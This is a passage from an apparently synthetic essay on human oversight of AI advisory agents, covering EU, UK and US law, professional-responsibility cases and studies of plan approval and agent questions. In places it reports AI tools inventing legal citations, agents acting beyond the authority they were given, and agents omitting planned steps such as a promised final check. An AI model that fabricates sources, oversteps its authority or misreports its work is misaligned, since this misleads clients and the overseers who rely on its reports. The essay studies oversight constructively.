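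The obligations haven't started. They were due in August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Advisory agents change often, sometimes with a new model every few months, so regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant.

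### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision, or a specific law allows it. When a firm relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

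Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a firm might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines on automated decisions finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person involved has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, after Uber drivers sued the company for deactivating their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't persuaded that the staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

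In December 2023, the Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

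The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain how it had calculated the score, and OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know.

A pension recommendation is probably not a decision in this sense, because the client is free to ignore it. The ruling matters more for professionals who decide things about other people, such as loan officers and insurers' doctors. If they almost always follow an agent's recommendation, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, even though a person signed off on it. But a reviewer may agree with an agent almost every time because the agent is almost always right. The SCHUFA test measures reliance, so it can't distinguish this reviewer from one who never reads the file.

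The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful. Earlier guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gives some idea of what to expect. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and be able to go against the recommendation.

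The British test applies to the person who takes the decision, while SCHUFA can apply to whoever produced the score. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it. Failing the test also has milder consequences in Britain. A firm can now take most solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions cover decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A British firm therefore has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed a decision, which may be an advantage of the looser rule.

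### American rules that turn on review

In American medicine, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether a professional can review its recommendations. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

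The FDA expects doctors to receive the information they need to check the software's advice. The National Law Review reports that this includes the intended patients, the medical information the software requires, and a plain-language account of how its developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and anything important that is unknown.

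Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software for time-critical decisions may also fail the condition, because the doctor may not be able to review the basis for its advice before she has to act. The FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The FDA also considers how automated the software is. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation, but the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

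Covington also points out that the guidance doesn't address AI, which is a problem for agents built on language models. A doctor can open the three studies an agent cites, but she can't easily tell which pages of a 300-page record it passed over, and a description of how the developers validated the model won't tell her either. The condition also requires only that the software make the review possible, not that the doctor carry it out, so a product could qualify even if hardly any of its users check anything.

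For lawyers, the main national guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The ABA can't discipline lawyers, but most states base their conduct rules on its model rules. LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) quotes the central duty, which is never to rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can do, but they needn't be AI experts. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* adds that uncritical reliance is "almost certainly malpractice".

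The ABA allows one shortcut that suits agents well. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all, if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*, a law firm's commentary, urges caution because nobody has defined an acceptable test. A short calculation supports this. Suppose she checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes. If the tool's true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of a clean sample is

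$$(1-p)^{50}$$

A sample of 50 summaries still has a 5% chance of containing no wrong ones when the error rate, *p*, is about 5.8%. A clean sample could therefore come from a set of 1,000 with nearly 60 wrong summaries. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong summary would harm the client.

American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body under government oversight. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. A separate rule requires a qualified supervisor to approve in advance most written communications sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must also supervise letters to individual clients, but it needn't approve each one in advance. If an AI agent drafts one letter recommending the same fund to 500 retail clients, a supervisor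 must approve it before it goes out. If the agent drafts 500 personal letters with different advice in each, the firm may only have to review a sample.

FINRA confirmed in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned that an AI agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user meant to give it, and that long chains of steps can make its results hard to trace. It said firms should consider where to put a person in the loop, how to log an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. The report creates no new legal duties, but it is more specific about agents than the ABA's opinion, which mostly deals with a lawyer reading the output of a single request.

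### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a competent person with the right information can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The 41 policies he examined restricted fully automated decisions, stressed that officials could overrule an algorithm, or required meaningful human involvement. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, citing experiments in which people followed bad advice from algorithms and overrode good advice.

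Green also argues that such policies are worse than useless, because a government can answer critics of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final word. The algorithm then stays in use, and the official takes the blame for its mistakes. This could also happen outside government. Under the FDA's review condition, a feature that lets doctors check a recommendation can help exempt the software from scrutiny by anyone else.

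Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to it, should then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. Similarly, a firm might have to test an advisory agent by having advisers review drafts containing known errors, and could use the agent only if they caught enough of them.

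*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about the AI Act. It describes an "accuracy-trust paradox" in which more accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people trust them more and so are less likely to notice when they fail. The post says Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. Article 14 does name automation bias, but the post has a point about the lack of a serious remedy, since telling people about a bias does little to correct it. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

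One reply is that the human is there for more than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles, including justifying a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, and slowing the process down. They agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human carelessly, but they want the law to state the person's role and give her what it requires. A pension adviser who is useless at checking projections might still be good at finding out what his client wants. This is a fair reply where a rule has such a purpose. It doesn't justify Article 14, whose declared aim is to prevent or minimise risks, and Green is right to ask for evidence that human oversight does this.

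Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum discussed the difficulties of demanding evidence in a 2025 paper on testing compliance with oversight requirements. Checklists are cheap but can miss whether oversight works, while experiments are expensive and their results depend on the setting. A trial with experienced advisers might not apply to new ones, and nobody has settled how soon to repeat it after the provider updates the model. These difficulties seem to count against demanding certainty more than against Green's proposal. A firm can plant a few errors in its drafts each month for very little money, and even a rough estimate of how many its advisers catch would be better evidence of oversight than a signature.

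Green's proposal could do harm if it held the reviewer to a higher standard than an adviser working alone. A firm that failed the test might go back to unaided advisers, who also make mistakes, or might not serve some clients at all. A fair trial would therefore compare the reviewed agent with the unaided adviser as well as with a perfect score. Green's case is also stronger for governments than for private advice, because a person usually can't take her benefits claim to a different government but can change advisers if she knows something is wrong.

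### The moral crumple zone

The well-known term for Green's worry about blame is "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a person in an automated system can protect the technology in the same way, by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots to make sense of confusing readings. They made serious errors, and all 228 people on board died. Elish thinks accounts of the crash put too much weight on those errors and too little on the automation that had prepared the pilots so badly for that moment.

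A person is in a moral crumple zone only if she is blamed for harm and lacked control over it. Someone who could easily have prevented the harm isn't in one, even if she is the only person who gets into trouble.

From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will let people claim compensation from the makers of defective software without proving negligence. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic agent could therefore have a claim against its maker as well as her doctor. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a pension client whose money runs out would still have to claim against her adviser's firm. The firm might then try to recover money from the agent's provider under their contract.

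### Lawyers and invented citations

American courts have punished many lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool made up. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed a filing that relied on six nonexistent cases. The two men didn't withdraw the cases even after the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and must make sure their filings are accurate.

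Schwartz couldn't stop ChatGPT from inventing cases, but he could have looked each one up in a legal database, and he had weeks to admit the mistake, so his situation isn't a moral crumple zone. Lawyers who sign a filing in an American federal court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, and checking that the cited cases exist is about the least that inquiry could involve.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one lawyer used several AI tools, including products made for legal research, to produce an outline. Lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, worked it into a brief without knowing that AI had been used, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong. Michael Wilner, the retired judge in charge of this part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but decided not to penalise any individual lawyer.

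Judge Anna Manasco reached nearly the opposite result in *Johnson v. Dunn* two months later. A lawyer at the firm Butler Snow had added invented citations from ChatGPT to two filings, against the firm's policy. She publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues whose names were on the filings, and removed all three from the case. She cleared the firm because she found it had taken reasonable precautions.

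Her decision looks more like a crumple zone, because it protected the organisation and punished the people nearest the error. But all three lawyers could have checked the citations. It is less clear whether a firm has done enough if it bans unverified AI output but leaves its lawyers too little time to verify it. In one English case, a solicitor relied on his client's research and filed a document with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. In its June 2025 response, the High Court in London addressed individuals and also told those in charge of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to prevent this.

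These cases are an easy test for professional responsibility, partly because an invented citation is simple to check, so the other side or the judge is likely to find it. But if a script overlooks a missing clause in one of 4,000 contracts, the lawyer can find the mistake only by repeating the work she delegated. If her firm expects her to sign anyway, and her client later sues her, Elish's description would fit much better.

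### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that helps impose penalties on welfare recipients. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model for part of the work.

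Deloitte answered for the failure as a firm, and no individual was publicly identified with it. The firm wasn't a moral crumple zone, because it had chosen the tools, set the deadlines and decided who would check the report. A more natural complaint is that it got off lightly, since it kept most of the money. The department published the report without noticing the errors and faced no penalty.

The department said the corrections left the report's substance and recommendations unchanged. Rudge doubted that anyone could trust recommendations produced by such a process. They could both be right, because a false reference doesn't make a conclusion false, but readers who didn't do the work need references to check it. If nobody at Deloitte opened the sources, readers have less reason to believe that anyone checked the reasoning.

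### Feeling responsible

Courts and clients can hold a professional responsible even if he doesn't feel responsible, but a reviewer who does feel responsible may try harder. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the researchers behind the four conditions, tested how an AI system's support affects that feeling. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights each. Something went wrong in every flight, such as a camera failing, and the person had seven seconds to choose a response or reject them all.

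The screen always showed six responses, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select from six, four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the system never greyed out the correct response. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever participants chose. They then rated how responsible they felt.

People with a single option felt clearly less responsible than those with more. They also felt that they had understood less and had less influence on the crash. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference between two, four and six options, so a designer could apparently remove most of the bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as some choice remained. But the support improved decisions only for the people with one option, who had nothing left to decide.

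The study is less clear on whether people shifted responsibility to the machine. Its abstract reports that ratings of the AI system's responsibility didn't change between groups, but its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The participants were also members of the public, and no real drone was involved. A pension adviser could lose his licence, so he may feel responsible for a letter however few options he has.

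The last flight is the most relevant to advisers. Nobody could have prevented that crash, but people with six options felt more responsible for it than people with one. An agent that offered the adviser three versions of a letter, all with a projection that stops at 85, might have the same effect. He would feel that he had chosen the advice, but his client would face the same risk whichever version he sent. If the agent gave him only an "approve" button, he might feel less responsible than he should, while his client and the ombudsman would still expect him to answer for the letter.

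## Intervening before there is a draft

An adviser who can only choose among three letters with the same projection has joined the work too late, because the agent has already settled the important questions. He could have settled some of them himself at an intervention point, a moment in the workflow when a person can redirect, correct, reject or stop the agent before the next step takes effect. The brief, the plan, the gathering of evidence and the analysis can each include one.

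### Sixteen analyses, one draft

The 65-year-old client can give up £12,000 a year in exchange for £240,000. Suppose the brief leaves four assumptions open, each with two defensible settings. Her "dynamic" questionnaire score might justify a fund with assumed growth of 6% a year before charges, or the adviser might give the score less weight and assume 5%. The comparison could count the full yearly charge of 1%, or only 0.5% if the rest pays for advice she would buy anyway. Inflation could be 2% or 3%, and the projection could end when she is 90 or 95. Together, these settings allow 16 possible analyses.

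With the same formula as before, her money runs out at these ages:

| | Inflation 2% | Inflation 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth 6%, charges 0.5% | 99 | 92 |
| Growth 6%, charges 1% | 95 | 90 |
| Growth 5%, charges 0.5% | 92 | 88 |
| Growth 5%, charges 1% | 90 | 87 |

The money lasts in six of the eight cases if the projection ends at 90, but in only two if it ends at 95. So eight of the 16 analyses make the transfer look affordable, and a finished draft normally shows only one of the analyses. The adviser could check every sum in that draft without learning that an equally careful analysis gives the opposite answer.

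Rules can remove some of this freedom. The FCA prescribes the inflation rate, which leaves a British firm with eight analyses to choose from. A firm could likewise fix the end date for all its advisers before any agent starts work.

### The brief

When briefing the agent, the adviser can change the question, the files and any standing instructions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, and one called his file of base instructions "the most important asset". Others left the default settings alone, including one who had little choice because another team had set up the agent.

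An adviser may well be in the same position with his firm's agent. To write a good brief, he needs to see the agent's defaults, because he can't correct an end date of 90 if he doesn't know about it. Writing the brief takes time but doesn't interrupt anything. The developers mainly struggled with how much to say. They explained things that seemed obvious, yet agents still misread goals when the instructions were too brief.

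Omissions from the brief get harder to repair as the agent works. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and then supplied it at different points in the agent's work. On one set of tasks, agents that were never given the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time, compared with 80% for agents that had it from the start. The success rate was 78% when the goal was supplied a tenth of the way through and 50% when it was supplied three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths of the way through, supplying it no longer helped.

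Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which data source to use, keeps its value until about halfway through a task, but their figures on the same tasks suggest that it loses most of its value sooner. Success was 33% without the information, 46% when it came a tenth of the way through, and 36% when it came at 30% or 50%. Some of these groups of tasks were small, so the early drop matters more than the exact figures. In the pension case, it is probably worth settling the question "should she move?" before the agent starts, because an agent that has been writing the case for moving will have chosen its evidence to match.

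A better brief can't close every gap, though. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with necessary information removed or obscured. Most of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun. The model's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task.

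### Approving the plan

Under plan approval, the agent proposes its steps and waits for a person to accept or change them. The pension adviser could add a missing step, such as a comparison with keeping the old pension, or remove one he considers irrelevant. The experimental results are less encouraging than one might expect, given that a plan is short and the person reviews it before anything has happened.

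He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, recruited 248 people online to work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and an alarm. Half the participants could edit the agent's plan and half had to accept it. Within each half, some could also approve or correct every action as the agent carried out the plan, while others had to let it run. This produced four groups:

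| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan stands | 54% correct | 53% correct |
| User can edit the plan | 47% correct | 56% correct |

The differences between these averages were not statistically significant, but the averages hide opposite effects on particular tasks. In a currency exchange task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. The plan for the alarm task was already right, and editing it lowered success from about 92% to 79%. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary, and checking its actions raised success from about 5% to 22%.

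People were also poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Three of the six plans had flaws, and among participants who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each one. Being able to edit made little difference. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The study ran the agent on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and the participants were not professionals. A current agent would write fewer bad plans, but its users would have more good plans that they could make worse by editing.

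A plan may be easier to judge if it states its assumptions. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. They then built a tool that makes a coding agent list its assumptions, the evidence for each, the options it rejected and the sources it couldn't reach. If an assumption has no evidence, the plan must include a test of it or state what follows if it is false. In a pension plan, one entry might read: "The projection ends at age 90, but no source supports this. If she lives to 95, the money may run out."

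Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in this format and one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the new format, they made 15 corrections to what the software should do, compared with seven in plan mode, and 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with six. They also felt more ready to let the agent proceed. But they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code, so some of that readiness may have come from the format rather than from a better understanding.

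Asking about assumptions may also help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI-written plan and draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions before judging the draft. This reduced their over-reliance (accepting wrong output) without adding to their mental load. Participants preferred an exercise in which they imagined changing a key step, but it worked less well.

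### When the work departs from the plan

Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading and would be reasonable if agents always kept to their plans.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent. The agent's standard instructions were to find the fault, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. The software did not enforce this plan, and the agent chose each action based on the information it had at that point, including a growing number of files and error messages. Compliance with the plan varied between models and fell by 13% on average on a harder set of problems. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the fault. Repeating the plan every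 five steps helped, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

Newer models also depart from plans. Felder and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the plans from their experiment, then checked whether the developers' own requests made it into the finished code. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests from the new format but only 11 of 18 from the ordinary plan modes. One developer had asked for a final check of the work against every requirement, which the agent included in the plan but never did.

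A pension agent could likewise promise a stress test in its plan and leave it out of the draft. The adviser can catch this by comparing the two, but he can't catch a choice the agent didn't state that way, because "project the personal pension" accurately describes all 16 analyses.

### Evidence and analysis

During evidence gathering, the adviser can add a document, replace an outdated one or supply a fact that isn't in any file. To do this well, he needs a list of what the agent opened, what it skipped and what it couldn't reach. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The illness of the client's husband may also be unrecorded.

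The list should come before the agent writes anything up. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that by the time a case reaches a reviewer, the system may already have selected what to treat as relevant.

Watching the agent work takes more effort to get the same information. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely did it, and one found that an agent wouldn't get back on track after a correction, so the run had to start again. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a trade-off between the fixed effort of reviewing every action and the expected effort of finding a failure at the end, tracing it and redoing the work. Check-ins at key milestones fall between the two, and 11 of 21 experienced users preferred them in a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on oversight of coding agents. For the pension, a natural milestone is after the file is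 complete and before the calculations begin.

During analysis, the adviser can change the assumptions and the method. He needs to see the agent's choices and which of them would change the recommendation, but he doesn't need to read the code. An agent can run all 16 projections almost as easily as one, so the main burden is the few minutes he spends reading the results.

A professional who sees the agent's results first can pick the assumptions that give the answer he wants, which may be the one that earns his firm a fee. It would be safer for him to record his own assumptions before he sees the agent's, a form of pre-commitment, and only then look at how much the answer varies.

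### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent should ask a question when the answer could change the advice and only a person can supply it. The file may lack information about the client's health. Two instructions may conflict, as when the adviser asks for a projection to age 90 and the firm's policy says 95. Or the recommendation may depend on whether the client cares more about a secure income or leaving money to her children. The adviser may not know which she prefers, in which case the agent's question should prompt him to phone her.

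An agent can answer many of its questions without asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one busy human. Each agent can search the records for a missing fact, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Searching takes time and may fail, while a question interrupts the human, takes time to answer and may delay other agents' questions. In this model, an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because the human can reply while the agent keeps working.

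The model assumes the agent knows what information it is missing, but real agents often don't. Trinh and colleagues tested four models on 300 tasks with missing, ambiguous and contradictory information. When given everything it needed, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, it solved 39% and 9%, and the other three models did worse on both. The researchers improved a smaller model's questions through training, so this weakness may be correctable.

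The problem remained in November 2026. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 43 planning problems, such as routes and staff rotas. The models could question a simulated colleague who knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, such as one van having to return by 10:00, while others sounded just as important but changed nothing. The models' first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the problems, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. The best performer, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly eight questions per problem. But the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions barely targeted the facts that mattered.

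The test was harder than working in a real office, because the simulated colleague refused to answer general questions like "any other constraints?" A pension adviser would answer that, though perhaps not completely. When real people played the colleague and the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

Agents may also ask questions too late, or not at all. In 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The questions came on average almost halfway through the work, which is too late for a question about the goal.

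None of this evidence shows how well agents recognise a choice that depends on a client's values. Trinh and colleagues accepted only gaps with a single unambiguous answer, and Tang and colleagues used software to calculate the best plan. Both studies needed a right answer to score against, and the pension client's choice doesn't have one. Such choices seem to come up often. In a trial of the agent *Magentic-UI* (2025), participants who edited its plans usually did so to add their own preferences. Until there is better evidence, an adviser shouldn't take an agent's silence to mean that there was nothing to decide.

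### What scientists want to keep

Scientists have thought about which decisions to keep for themselves because their fields have rules about method as well as results. Ai2 published interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists in November 2026. They were mostly glad to hand over large datasets, coding, record-keeping and administration, but were more protective of the judgment involved. They also wanted to know whether an agent had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened. Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how to evaluate them.

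Some interventions, such as controlling which files an agent can read, must come early. If a pension agent reads medical records that the client never agreed to share, the adviser can delete the paragraph that mentions them, but he can't undo the access. The scientists also worried about their own abilities. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students, and another scientist doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing.

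The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, and Ai2 makes research agents itself. The interviews are good evidence of what some scientists want, but they don't show that keeping these decisions leads to better science.

### Whether early checks use up the time saved

One objection is that a professional who approves the brief, the plan, the evidence and the assumptions might as well do the work themselves. The experiments give this some support. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants who could edit plans and check actions were paid for ten minutes beyond the expected half-hour, and their results were not significantly better overall. Felder and colleagues' new format raised the average time for review and revision from 8.2 to 18.0 minutes. Every program passed the researchers' tests of basic behaviour whichever format the developer used,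 although those tests missed some unfinished work.

Early checks are often hard to justify on time alone. If an early check takes ten minutes and a late correction takes an hour, checking saves time only when it prevents a late correction in more than one file in six. Agents can also redraft quickly, which shortens late corrections, although developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study felt they had to review everything again after each revision.

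The better argument for intervening early is that some mistakes are never corrected later. An adviser who reads a sound projection to age 90 has no reason to ask for another, and the client may discover the problem 25 years later. This argument applies only to choices that matter a great deal and can't be seen in the draft, so it doesn't justify stopping the agent at every step. Participants in the *Magentic-UI* trial found it excessive to approve low-risk actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Mitchell and colleagues warn that repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

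For the pension transfer, it might be enough for the agent to stop once, before the calculations, and list its sources, open assumptions and any questions for the client on a single page. It could value the old pension while it waited for the client's answers. A routine letter confirming her change of address wouldn't need a stop.

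## Reviewing, overriding and stopping

The adviser can edit, reject or override the finished pension draft. He may also be able to stop the agent while it works, or withdraw a letter the client has already received. These five powers depend on different things, so an adviser can have one without the others.

### Five powers

Editing changes part of a draft and keeps the rest. It works only if the change carries through to everything that depends on it. If the adviser moves the end of the projection from 85 to 95, the chart and perhaps the recommendation have to change as well. An agent can redo them quickly, but the adviser must then check a partly new draft.

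If the reviewer rejects a draft, the client receives nothing. This protects her from a bad letter but leaves her without an answer, possibly while a deadline on the transfer offer gets closer. Someone must have time to do the work another way, which could be a problem at a firm that has cut staff because agents do the drafting.

Overriding replaces the agent's recommendation with the reviewer's own decision. If the agent recommends a pension transfer and the adviser thinks the client should keep her existing pension, he needs the authority to say so and enough knowledge of the case to defend his decision. He needs to know more to override a draft than to reject it, because he has to work out the right recommendation himself rather than only notice that something looks wrong.

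Stopping ends the agent's work before its next step takes effect. To do this, the adviser must know that the agent is running and have a control that works even when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

To withdraw advice, he needs a record of who received which version, a way to reach them, and enough time before they act on it. A phone call may be enough while the client is still deciding. Once her pension has moved, withdrawing the letter corrects the record but normally won't restore her £12,000 a year.

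### Checking a draft

An adviser can tell whether the letter makes sense by reading all of it, but he has to compare it with other information to find out whether it is true.

He can start by tracing the claims the recommendation depends on. For example, the draft may say the old pension rises with prices, while the scheme's rules cap the rise at 2.5% a year. A link to the rules shows only that the document exists, so he has to open it and find the passage. He probably can't do this for every sentence, but he can for the five or six that would change the advice if they were false.

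He can roughly check the main figure without software. £240,000 divided by £12,000 is 20, so if the fund only keeps up with inflation after charges, the money lasts 20 years, until the client is 85. If it earns 5% a year on top of inflation, it produces £12,000 in today's money every year and never runs out. A projection with modest growth should therefore end after 85. If the draft shows 82, something is wrong. To catch smaller errors, he would have to enter the assumptions into a separate calculator, because rerunning the agent's own spreadsheet would repeat any mistake in its formulas.

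Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the draft points to them. The adviser has to compare the draft with the client's file and with a list of what a pension recommendation should cover, such as what her husband would receive if she died first. The list works best if he writes it before reading the draft. Software, including a second AI, can help with all three kinds of check.

### Whether the check saves time

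Reviewing an agent's draft saves time only if drafting, checking and repairing it take less of the professional's time than doing the work unaided. If *D* is the time he spends getting the draft, *C* the time he spends checking it, *p* the chance that he finds something to repair, *R* the time a repair takes and *U* the time the whole job would take him alone, the condition is

$$D + C + pR < U$$

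Suppose the adviser would need six hours to prepare the pension recommendation on his own. With the agent, he spends 30 minutes on the brief and the agent's questions, then 90 minutes checking the draft. In three drafts out of ten, he finds a problem that takes two hours to fix, which adds 36 minutes on average. The total is 2 hours 36 minutes, so he saves more than half his time.

The saving can disappear even if the agent gets only a little worse. If the draft's citations are so poor that he has to reread the whole file, the check might take four hours. If half the drafts then need a three-hour repair, the average total is six hours.

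An adviser who signs everything unread would score best on this formula, because he spends no time checking or correcting errors. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing ways of working that give the client equally good advice. Few studies measure both time and quality, but one in medicine comes close.

### Physicians reviewing AMIE's drafts

AMIE is a conversational system from Google that questions patients and proposes diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a "guardrailed" version that could take a patient's history but had to leave individual advice to a physician. One part of the system held the conversation, while another checked each reply for advice and rewrote it if necessary. A third part then drafted a message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan.

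The reviewing physician saw the full transcript, the note and the message side by side. She could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She couldn't stop the conversation because it had ended before she reviewed it.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases, going through each case once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write up their findings for review. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or AMIE had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the work, including the notes before and after editing.

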